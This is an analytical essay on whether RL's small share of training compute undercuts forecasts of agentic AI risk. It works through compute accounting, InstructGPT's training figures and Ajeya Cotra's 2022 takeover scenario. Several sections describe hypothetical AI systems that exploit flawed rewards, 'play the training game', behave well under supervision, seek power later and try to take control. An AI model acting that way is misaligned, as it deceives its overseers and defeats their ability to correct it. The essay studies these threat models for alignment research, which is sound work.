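# The small share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning as an objection to forecasts of agentic AI risk

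## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the objection in outline

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI system produces outputs or actions, a person or program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring ones more likely. RL is central to many forecasts of serious risk from AI. The worry is that rewarding AI systems for getting results will produce agents, meaning systems that plan and act on their own over many steps, and that some of them will pursue goals their makers never intended.

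One objection to these forecasts is that developers have used little reinforcement learning (RL). A language model spends most of its training learning to predict text. According to figures in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), training the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2% of the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train GPT-3 itself. If so little training could hardly change what a model is disposed to do, forecasters who attribute the danger to RL are wrong about its source.

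### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training the model means adjusting these parameters.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather text from the web, books and code, and adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The text often amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, and each trillion takes up about 3 to 5 terabytes. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

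Any later training of a base model is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the same prediction task but train the model on written examples of the behaviour they want, such as a request followed by a good answer. The model is still imitating text, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen set.

In RL, by contrast, the model learns from its own attempts. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the scores. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result against a known answer or a test suite. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each prompt several times and compares each score with the group's average.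 It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model being trained.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran the whole sequence at small scale on chess. They pretrained small models on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them on puzzles with candidate lines of play written out before the answer, and then applied RL to further puzzles. In the RL stage, a model got a reward of 1 if every move of its solution was right and 0 otherwise. It received no worked solution to copy, and any reasoning that led to the right moves earned the same reward.

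### What the forecasts claim

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) set out the forecast for a hypothetical, very capable system that developers pretrain and then fine-tune with RLHF on a wide range of computer tasks. Scores are imperfect, so training will sometimes reward the system for exploiting their flaws. In an early experiment they cite, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the human judges. Difficult tasks also reward planning, and Ngo and colleagues expect capable systems to learn to plan towards "internally-represented goals", meaning that such systems would consistently choose behaviour by predicting whether it will bring about a favoured set of outcomes. The goals a system learns depend on what was correlated with reward in training,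 which may not be what the developers intended. For instance, more resources help with many tasks, so training could reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in its own right. A system with such a goal and enough knowledge of its own situation would have reason to behave well under supervision and seek power afterwards. Ngo and colleagues defend this as a hypothesis, and they call it an open question how far existing networks plan towards goals at all.

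The objection is easiest to test as a claim about a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do or pursue across situations, including situations unlike its training. Experimenters can measure dispositions, while goals and motives are hard to observe.

### The objection in three premises

Set out in full, it runs:

1. RL takes a small share of training compute.
2. A small share of training compute cannot change a model's dispositions much.
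3. The share will stay small in the systems that the forecasts are about.

Conclusion: RL will not give those systems dangerous goals.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about training so far, though companies don't publish the records that would confirm it. Premise 2 is a claim about how training works, and premise 3 is a prediction. For future systems, the conclusion depends on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 matters mainly as the reason to believe premise 3, since a share that has been small so far may stay small. The objection also does not address the possibility that a model could pick up bad dispositions from its pretraining text, so its conclusion is narrower than the claim that AI is safe.

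*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, contains a similar argument. He points out that RLHF uses vastly less compute than pretraining and that its usual set-up keeps the weights from drifting far. RL with verifiable rewards uses more compute, but he thinks most of it goes into generating attempts, with relatively few weight updates. He therefore describes the later stages as "privileging some pretrained behavioral patterns over other pretrained behavioral patterns". However, he expects a future kind of AI, with RL at its core, to be ruthlessly misaligned by default. Even for language models, he says this rule of thumb may fail if RL with verifiable rewards scales up enough. He thus accepts premise 1 and something like premise 2 for the models he was writing about, but does not rely on premise 3.

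The forecasters' own reply also disputes premise 3. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, her 2022 scenario of an AI takeover, Ajeya Cotra said that the dangerous model would be larger than existing models and trained on more data and on harder, more diverse tasks, but with the same basic techniques. On that view, one would expect the share to be small in 2022, before the harder training begins. A forecaster who gives this reply can accept premises 1 and 2 entirely.

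That may be granting too much. If premise 2 is false, the objection fails whether or not the share grows, because a little RL would be enough to change what a model pursues. But defeating the objection does not establish the forecast. A model could undergo an immense amount of RL and still have harmless dispositions, depending on which behaviour was rewarded and how what it learned generalised to new situations.

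Premise 2 is also ambiguous. If a developer doubles the pretraining compute for its next model and repeats the RL run exactly, the RL-to-pretraining ratio (RL compute divided by pretraining compute) halves, but the RL run still has as many episodes and updates as before. The ratio is the right measure if longer pretraining makes dispositions harder to shift, but the absolute amount of RL matters more if longer pretraining makes them easier to shift or has no effect. Only experiments can determine which effect longer pretraining has.

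### Counting compute

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is 10¹⁵ × 86,400, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

To process one token, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. This is the forward pass. Learning from the token requires a backward pass as well, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) sets out the sum: 2N plus 4N makes 6N per token. Hence the standard estimate for pretraining:

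pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula closely matches OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, while OpenAI reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

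Supervised fine-tuning costs the same 6N per token. RL costs more, because the model must first write the text that it learns from. As *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) breaks it down, generating a token takes 2N and the later update on that token takes 6N:

RL compute ≈ 8 × parameters × generated tokens

If a reference model also has to process every token, that adds another 2N, so Shen and colleagues use 10N for their chess runs. Some implementations need another forward pass to recover the probabilities the model assigned when it generated the text, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 12N for this case. In models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number of active parameters.

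The parameter count cancels when RL compute is divided by pretraining compute for the same model. At 8N per generated token, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute is four thirds of the ratio of generated tokens to pretraining tokens. A model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens reaches a compute ratio of 0.02 after generating 150 billion tokens in RL. It would have to generate 7.5 trillion to reach a ratio of 1, at which RL accounts for half of the combined compute.

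The factor of 8 assumes that the model trains once on every token it generates. Real runs depart from this, because developers may discard attempts or stop them early. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts sampling and updates separately, at 2N per token in sampling and 6N per token in an update. In the baseline run of *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trained an agent with 8 billion parameters, generation took 89% of the compute and updates took 11%. At 2N and 6N per token, the model processed about 24 tokens during generation (including the prompts it had to read) for every token it trained on. So Byrnes's remark about compute going into attempts rather than updates fits at least one recent agent run, though the 8N formula would put generation at only a quarter of the compute.

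### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

Companies rent or own chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), and pay for them by the hour rather than by the FLOP, whether or not the chips are busy. A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that goes into the model's calculations, and it is usually lower in RL than in pretraining.

The main reason is that a model writes one token at a time. It can process a whole prompt in a single pass, but it needs a separate pass for each token of the response, and these passes must run in sequence, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. On every pass the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, which is slow. A comment on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* puts the speed of Nvidia's H200 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and its memory bandwidth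 at 4.8 × 10¹² bytes a second. The chip therefore has to perform about 200 operations on each byte it fetches, or some of its computing capacity goes unused. Generating many responses in parallel helps, since one fetch then serves all of them, but it takes a great many responses to use the chip fully.

RL systems also spend time waiting. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 730 GPU-hours for an RLHF run and 65 for alternatives that learned from fixed data, with the same number of samples. Part of the gap arose because the several models in the RLHF system had to wait for one another. That system was far from fully optimised, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

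Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of the research institute Epoch AI had to convert between these units to estimate what companies spend on training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), they divide a run's FLOP by the chip's peak speed times its utilisation to get the chip's working time, then multiply that time in hours by a rental price. They assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL, a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (for Nvidia's H800 chip) and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

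A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens in pretraining and 750 billion in RL. The example assumes 25% utilisation in pretraining, 10% in RL, and a price of $2 an hour.

| | Pretraining | RL | RL-to-pretraining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ | 0.10 |
| GPU-hours | 6.7 million | 1.7 million | 0.25 |
| Dollars | 13.5 million | 3.4 million | 0.25 |

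The same run gives a ratio of a tenth in one unit and a quarter in the others. The ratio in dollars matches the ratio in GPU-hours here only because a GPU-hour costs the same in both stages. The two would differ if the developer generated text on cheaper chips, or if the dollar figure included paying the people who write and grade tasks.

The size of the correction is quite uncertain. Denain and Wu give 1 to 10% for RL in their appendix but 5 to 20% in their main text. With the appendix's middle values, about 3% for RL and 23% for pretraining, the GPU-hour ratio in the example would be around 0.7.

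The right unit depends on the premise. Budgets limit how far companies can scale RL, so dollars bear on premise 3. Dollars are poor evidence on premise 2, because an idle chip costs money without changing the model. FLOP are better evidence, although they include generation, which changes no parameters until an update follows. If a company reports that it spent as much on RL as on pretraining, and means GPU-hours, the ratio of RL to pretraining FLOP is 0.4 at the utilisation rates in the table and about 0.14 at those in the appendix.

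## InstructGPT in 2022: less than two percent of pretraining compute

The figure of less than 2% comes from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions. OpenAI reported the training compute in petaflop/s-days, which measure operations, so the figures need no conversion from GPU-hours or dollars. However, most of the compute that OpenAI counted under the RL stage was probably not spent on RL.

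### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labellers, to write and rank text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI used their work to train InstructGPT in three steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, most written by the labellers and the rest by customers trying out earlier versions of the models. The replies averaged 38 tokens on the labellers' prompts and 88 on the customers'. They totalled roughly 600,000 tokens, compared with 300 billion in GPT-3's pretraining.

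OpenAI then trained the second model in RLHF, the reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, each showing which of two replies the labeller preferred. The reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, learned from these pairs to score any reply. The difference between two replies' scores is the log-odds that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring one, so labellers should prefer a reply that scores one point higher about 73% of the time.

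In the RL step, the model wrote a reply to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. The model never had to act, observe the result and act again, as the agents in the forecasts would. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these episodes on about 31,000 prompts, so the model attempted each prompt about eight times. The algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), discourages any single update from changing the model's output probabilities much. Each update used 64 episodes, so the run had 4,000 updates.

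OpenAI also mixed pretraining text into the RL step, using eight pretraining examples for every RL episode. Its first RL runs had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage, and training it to predict text during RL reduced the decline.

### What the compute figures cover

For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the costs were as follows.

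| Stage | Training material | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 300 billion tokens | 3,640 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 prompts with written replies | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RL with pretraining text mixed in | 256,000 episodes and about 2 million pretraining examples | 60 | 1.6% |

The two fine-tuning stages used 64.9 petaflop/s-days in total, or 1.8% of pretraining compute. The sum includes 4.9 petaflop/s-days for a supervised model trained on the labellers' replies for 16 passes. The RL run started from a different supervised model, trained for two passes with some pretraining text added, but the difference is too small to matter here.

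The figures leave out the reward model, the experimental runs OpenAI needed to find good settings, and the labellers' time. Training the reward model would have added only about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day, even if every reply it learned from had been as long as the model could handle. OpenAI's researchers did not itemise the other costs, but they put the whole effort, including data collection and experiments, at a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. The figures describe only the research models, because OpenAI later offered its customers updated versions made by a slightly different method.

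The pretraining text matters much more. At the standard rates, an RL episode takes 8N operations per token and a pretraining example takes 6N, where N is the number of parameters. If episodes and examples both filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, then for every 8N operations on an episode, OpenAI would have used 8 × 6N, or 48N, on the eight pretraining examples that went with it. The episodes would account for only a seventh of the combined compute.

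This assumption gives about 8 petaflop/s-days for the episodes and 50 for the pretraining text. The total of 58 is close to the 60 that OpenAI reported, so the assumption can't be far from OpenAI's own accounting. The episodes, which are the RL in the strict sense, then took about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. The real share was probably lower, since the prompts averaged 166 tokens and OpenAI capped replies at 1,000.

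For 2022, premise 1 (that RL takes a small share of training compute) is even better supported than the headline figure suggests. This also makes premise 2 more important, because any change in behaviour that the RL episodes produced took only a fraction of a percent of the compute.

### What OpenAI inferred from the figure

Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike announced the models in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). They wrote that one way to think about the training is that it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with well-worded prompts. They reasoned that the training procedure had a "limited ability to teach the model new capabilities" because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

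OpenAI argued that because fine-tuning uses a small share of compute, it has a limited effect on a model's capabilities, meaning what the model can do given the right prompt. But fine-tuning can change a model's dispositions a great deal without adding any capabilities.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more story prompts in decent French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. OpenAI's researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often this happened. But GPT-3 could plainly write French already, and InstructGPT differed in how it used that ability when asked for a story.

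The word "unlocks" therefore supports the objection less than it may seem to. If fine-tuning mostly selects among things a model can already do, the risk depends on which of them it selects and how much training the selection takes. Text on the web contains plenty of scheming and deceit, and a base model can continue such text. A small fine-tuning run might make a model more or less inclined to deceive even if it could teach the model nothing new about deceit.

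The effect of prompting also gives reason to doubt that compute measures how much behaviour can change. Two OpenAI researchers spent an hour each competing to find the best introductory text to place before GPT-3's prompts. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, but preferred it to GPT-3 with introductory examples in its prompt only 71 ± 4% of the time. A few lines of text had closed part of the gap without using any training compute. Their effect lasts only while they stay in the prompt, whereas training changes what the model does by default. Still, if a paragraph can shift a model's behaviour that far, one can't infer that a training run must have a small effect because it used little compute.

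### Who took the step from capabilities to motives

Steven Byrnes came close to making this argument in late 2023. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he remarks in brackets that RLHF is just a fine-tuning step and that, in his opinion, "most of the behavioral inclinations are coming from pretraining". He gives no compute figure, and he argues from the kind of learning that happens in pretraining, not from the amount of compute. He makes the remark while comparing language models with people. After pretraining, a language model outputs the text it predicts, so it imitates human writing automatically, whereas people imitate one another because they want to, which Byrnes traces to past rewards.

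Byrnes also doesn't conclude that AI is safe. If future AI is trained much like current language models, he finds many of the optimistic arguments plausible, and many of the pessimistic ones too. But he doesn't expect it to be trained that way, and he asks the optimists to disavow their essay if it isn't. He added the compute comparison later, in *Foom & Doom 2*.

Byrnes was answering two optimists, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The arguments of theirs that he quotes don't rest on the small share of compute spent on reinforcement learning, and neither do those in another critique, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, though Pope and Belrose might seem the most likely people to have raised that objection.

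Pope and Belrose argue that developers can read and alter every parameter of a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Gradient descent, which works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the score, would therefore tend to break up any mechanism behind a secret plan to kill people, since the same parameters could be improving the score instead. Pope and Belrose also argue that human values can't be very complex, and so are easy to learn, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years.

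The argument about gradient descent works only if training is effective at changing what a model pursues. Anyone who relied on fine-tuning to remove a secret plan would therefore have to reject premise 2, the claim that such a small share of training can't change dispositions much. The critics' replies don't depend on compute either. *Some quick thoughts* argues that a capable AI with almost any goal could see that it needed a high score for now. It would then score well, and training would put no pressure on the goal to change. Byrnes points out that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, though he suspects that brains learn by a cruder method than gradient descent.

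Another optimistic argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other goal behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. The argument depends on the order in which a model acquires concepts and goals. Pretraining scores each predicted token separately, so it doesn't encourage long-term goals, but it does teach the model concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically. Fine-tuning then only has to direct the model towards these concepts, and it can do so before a rival long-term goal has formed. If a modest amount of fine-tuning is enough to give the model good goals in this way, a modest amount of badly scored fine-tuning might give it bad ones.

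Some writers picture a base model as a simulator that can continue a text as any of many characters, some with goals and some without. In this picture, RLHF makes the helpful assistant the default character. This fits Byrnes's remark well, because pretraining supplies all the characters. But it leaves open how much training it takes to replace one character with another, which is the subject of premise 2.

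None of these arguments uses RL's small share of compute as a reason to conclude that RL will not give a model dangerous goals. The full objection is therefore a reconstruction that combines a figure OpenAI used to explain a limit on capabilities with a view about behaviour that Byrnes held on other grounds. It is still worth testing, because each part sounds reasonable and because the reply that RL's share would grow, which Cotra's scenario supports, makes most sense as an answer to it.

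### How much behaviour the small share changed

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, which suggests that a small share of compute can change a model's dispositions a lot. Even when OpenAI applied the same three steps to a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, labellers preferred its output to that of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

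Models of all sizes were trained for the same number of RL episodes, and the compute needed for a run grows with the number of parameters, so the RL stage for the small model would have taken about 60/135 of a petaflop/s-day, or less than half of one. For these customers' prompts, that stage did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had produced some.

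The RL step accounts for only part of the improvement. Labellers rated GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with well-chosen examples in its prompt higher, the supervised models higher still, and the RL models highest. How much each step contributed hardly matters for premise 2, because the supervised step used an even smaller share of the compute than the RL step. It matters more for a forecast that attributes danger to RL in particular.

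OpenAI's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common human falsehoods, give some idea of how much RL itself contributed. With automatic grading, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25% of the time, the supervised model 27% and the RL model 75%, or 69% when pretraining text was mixed into the RL training. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that automatic grading overstated the RL models' gains. Overall, they report that InstructGPT was truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the labellers liked its output on ordinary prompts.

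Some of the change carried over to situations that were rare in training, as one would expect of a disposition. More than 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English and very little concerned code, yet InstructGPT could answer questions about programs and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. OpenAI did not measure how often, but noticed that the model often replied in English to prompts in other languages.

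InstructGPT also picked up an unwanted habit of hedging. The labellers had instructions to reward replies that admitted uncertainty, and OpenAI's researchers suspect that this caused it. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

Offensive text is a more serious case. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction it did no better. When prompted to be as biased and offensive as possible, it scored 0.40 for toxicity on an automated scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Labellers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness during training, and the model had become more likely to follow instructions, whether to be respectful or offensive.

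Premise 2 fails on this evidence if it is read broadly, as a claim about how a model tends to behave. A defender could still make the narrower claim that a long-term goal might take far more training to instil than instruction-following, which might be a shallow disposition because the base model could already do the task. InstructGPT can't settle this, because its episodes ended after a single reply and OpenAI's tests did not look for goals that persist from one situation to another. Later experiments, in which much smaller fine-tuning runs changed behaviour broadly, are a better test of the narrower claim.

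### The penalty for drifting

Compute was not the only limit on how far InstructGPT could move. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model strayed from its starting point. For a prompt x and a reply y, the model was trying to maximise

r(x, y) − β × log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, and p₀ is the probability that the supervised model gave to it before RL began. OpenAI set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02. If RL has made a reply 100 times as probable, the logarithm of p/p₀ is 4.6 and the penalty is about 0.09 points. The penalty reaches one point when the logarithm is 50. For a 100-token reply, RL would have to make each token about 1.65 times as probable, on average, to reach that level.

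The penalty guards against errors in the reward model, which only approximates what labellers want. A model trained only to maximize the reward model's scores will eventually produce replies that score well but that people would dislike.

It also sets an end point that does not depend on compute. With a fixed reward model and unlimited training, the formula's best solution gives each reply its probability under the supervised model multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.02, a one-point lead in score multiplies a reply's odds against another reply by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and 4,000 updates probably did not bring the model close to that. At β = 2, the same lead multiplies the odds by only 1.65, and further training will not take the model past that.

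To try to undo the losses on standard tests, OpenAI raised the penalty to as high as 2 on its smallest model, though here the penalty was for moving away from GPT-3 itself. Rewards fell sharply, as expected from the formula, but the losses were not fully repaired. Mixing in pretraining text worked better.

The penalty constrains the model less than it may seem to. OpenAI normally measured drift from the supervised model, so the penalty did not count changes that supervised fine-tuning had already made to GPT-3. The penalty also applies to the probabilities of replies to the training prompts, so it does not directly limit how far the parameters move or how the model responds to prompts unlike those in training.

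RL lowered scores on some standard tests even though a penalty applied to every departure from the model's starting point. On SQuADv2, a test of answering questions about a passage, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 64 out of 100 without examples in the prompt, and the supervised model scored 58. After RL, the score was 44 without pretraining text and 60 with it. The run without pretraining text used a fraction of a percent of pretraining compute, yet it scored 14 points below the supervised model on an ability that the training was not meant to change.

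A model may stay close to its starting point after RLHF for at least two reasons. The run may have been too short to change it further, or the penalty may have limited the change. Only the first reason involves compute. A developer who wants more change from the same number of episodes can lower β without using more compute.

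## Ajeya Cotra's 2022 scenario and the reply that the share would grow

An InstructGPT episode ended after one reply of at most 1,000 tokens. In the scenario Cotra posted in July 2022, the model learns from episodes that can run to many millions of steps. If dangerous AI needs training of that kind, RL would take a much larger share of the compute, so the InstructGPT figures are poor evidence about such AI. This is the reply to premise 3, the claim that the share will stay small. It is an inference from the kind of training Cotra describes, since she does not state RL's share of compute in the post or its appendices.

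### How Alex learns

In the scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research and development using an ordinary computer. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that its training method is good enough to succeed, and that the company takes only basic and obvious safety measures. She explores what would follow if all of this happened, without claiming that it will.

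She calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks". For simplicity, she has Alex receive an image of the computer screen and respond with a keystroke. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data. It then learns to imitate people by producing the keystroke a person would have made after a given series of screens. Magma might get the examples by recording its employees' laptops. By the end of this stage, Alex does roughly what a person would do at a computer, instead of pressing keys at random.

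Magma then trains Alex with RL in episodes of many timesteps. At each timestep, Alex sees the screen, acts, sees the result and sometimes gets a reward. Training pushes it to maximise its total reward up to the end of the episode. The tasks include olympiad mathematics, StarCraft, poker, writing software and giving business advice. People judge much of the work, but they may defer to an automatic measure such as the score in a game. In some tasks, Alex may see a chance to cheat without its opponent noticing, and Magma may give it a much lower reward for winning that way than for losing honestly.

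A single episode might cover a whole piece of research. The example in the *Appendices* to the post goes from an odd phenomenon through hypotheses and experiments to a written paper. Magma also keeps training Alex after deployment, rewarding it for how well its copies do their research.

Cotra doesn't expect events to be this simple. She mainly expects the first systems powerful enough to transform the world to have learned many of their abilities over years, as earlier versions did real work. If that learning is RL, as it is for Alex, RL's share of training compute would keep rising long after pretraining ended.

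Alex differs from existing models in its tasks, data and scale, not in technique, so Cotra thinks a team could start immediately if it had a suitable untrained network, the money to hire a huge number of people to write and judge tasks, and enough compute to run the network for a very long time. She gives no specific figure for the compute, and her description covers all the stages together.

### Where the argument needs a lot of RL

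Cotra argues that Alex becomes a good planner and comes to understand its own training. It then learns to "play the training game", which means doing whatever scores best, even when it knows its makers intended something else. Later, as people lose track of what its many copies are doing, it tries to take control.

Planning is the part of the scenario that depends most on extensive RL. Imitation makes Alex behave roughly like a person, but Magma wants it to solve problems in ways people haven't thought of. Cotra expects Magma to train Alex on many tasks that reward long-range planning and unusual solutions.

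The variety of training tasks matters as well as the amount of training. A model that meets only a few kinds of task can get by on simple rules that worked before. The *Appendices* point out that the more often a model faces something unfamiliar, the more it gains by working out how to score well in that particular episode. A million extra episodes of the same game would add a lot of compute but very little pressure to do this, so RL's share of compute is only a rough measure of what matters in Cotra's argument.

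Alex needs much less RL to understand its own situation. It can learn what a reward is and how companies train models from text in pretraining. Cotra therefore suggests in the *Appendices* that it may adopt the policy of maximising reward "nearly immediately" once RL begins. If she is right, premise 2 (that a small share can't change dispositions much) is false for the disposition that worries her most.

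The amount of RL does matter in Cotra's answer to a more hopeful argument. According to that argument, Alex is too weak to cheat successfully early in training, so it might learn to dislike clever tricks and keep that aversion as it grows more capable, much as most adults don't steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra doubts that such an aversion would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. However, a short RL stage would contain fewer of those rewards, so a model might finish it with its early aversion intact. The objection is probably strongest against this part of her case, because it depends on training going on for long enough.

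### Why harder tasks would raise the share

The first argument that the share would grow is that harder tasks require more attempts. An algorithm like GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail. If a model gets a task right half the time, a group of eight attempts will include both successes and failures 99% of the time. If it gets the task right only one time in a hundred, the figure falls to 8%, and the developer needs about 13 times as many groups to get the same number of useful ones.

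Longer tasks also need more tokens per attempt. A model can answer a factual question in a sentence, but an agent repairing a program may read many files, run the program, study the error and try again several times before its result can be scored.

Finally, developers run out of human examples to imitate. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* gives the example of a simulated robot's backflip, which RL can reinforce even if nobody can demonstrate it. In 2025 Steven Byrnes offered the more ambitious example of an AI that thinks of a new kind of business, founds the company and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. Founders don't write down every thought, so developers have no such record to train on.

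It is harder to establish how often developers would be forced to use RL. The person arguing with Byrnes suggested building an assistant for chief executives first and using it to collect the missing data. Byrnes also proposed a simpler test, superhuman play at a version of chess in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, but withdrew it when another commenter pointed out that one could edit the rules in an old chess program. *Think carefully* also treats the backflip as weak evidence that RL is a good way to produce agents, since someone who could do a backflip and had the time could have supplied examples instead. The argument that the share would grow requires only that RL is often the practical choice when examples are missing.

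### A worked example

Suppose that a developer pretrains a model on 15 trillion tokens and then runs 10 million RL episodes of 1,000 tokens each. RL generates 10 billion tokens. At the standard rates of 8N operations per RL token and 6N per pretraining token, the RL-to-pretraining ratio is

(8 × 10¹⁰) / (6 × 1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%

The developer then moves to tasks that take 100,000 tokens, and later runs ten times as many episodes as well.

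| Episodes | Tokens per episode | Tokens generated in RL | RL-to-pretraining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10 billion | 0.09% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1 trillion | 9% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 10 trillion | 89% |

In the last row, RL accounts for 47% of the combined compute. The model size and algorithm are the same in every row, so the example fits Cotra's claim that the difference lies in the tasks.

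The share doesn't have to rise, though, because pretraining grows too. The 15 trillion tokens in the example are 50 times what GPT-3 had. If a developer repeated InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes on that model, at 1,000 tokens each, the ratio would be about 0.002%. RL would have to grow fiftyfold to keep the same share. If episodes became 100 times as long, a developer on a fixed budget could also run a hundredth as many, which would leave the ratio at 0.09%.

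The reply therefore assumes that developers will find long, difficult training worth the money. In the 2022 discussion of Cotra's scenario, a doctoral student at Cambridge doubted this, arguing that performance drops quickly when feedback becomes sparse. Most of the academics the student had spoken to didn't expect existing RL methods, language models and human feedback to get much closer to general AI. If they were right, developers would have little reason to pay for the training in the last row of the table.

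Scoring could also hold the share down. Judging the 10 million short episodes at one minute each would take about 83 years of full-time labour, which a company could divide among a few hundred contractors. Judging 100 million long episodes at an hour each would take 50,000 years. Cotra expects Magma to use automatic scores as well, but she gives human judgement the central role. A run as large as the one in the last row would almost certainly need programs to do most of the scoring.

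### Effective horizon length

Cotra had already tried to estimate how much compute it takes to train a model on long tasks. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the computing power of the human brain, among other reference points, to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. By "transformative AI" she means AI powerful enough to bring about a very different future, mainly by speeding up science and technology.

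Effective horizon length is one of the quantities in that estimate. It is the amount of data a model has to process, on average, before the training procedure can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, meaning the time a person would take to get through the same material. For GPT-3 the horizon is about one second, because every token shows whether the prediction was good. It could be a full day for an agent that finds out only at the end of a day's work whether it succeeded. In outline,

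training compute ≈ compute per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points

With the number of data points fixed, training with a one-hour horizon takes 3,600 times as much compute as training with a one-second horizon. Cotra applied the estimate to training as a whole, but the same scaling could also increase RL's share. Suppose each pretraining token counts as one second and RL with a one-hour horizon needs only a thousandth as many data points as pretraining. The model would still process 3.6 times as many tokens in RL as in pretraining, and RL would use 4.8 times as much compute.

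In 2020 Cotra thought that efficient learning was the ability most likely to require long horizons. To practise learning a hard video game or a new branch of mathematics, a model would have to go through the whole process many times, and each attempt would take about as long as a person needs to learn the skill. Partly for this reason, her median estimate for the horizon was several subjective hours.

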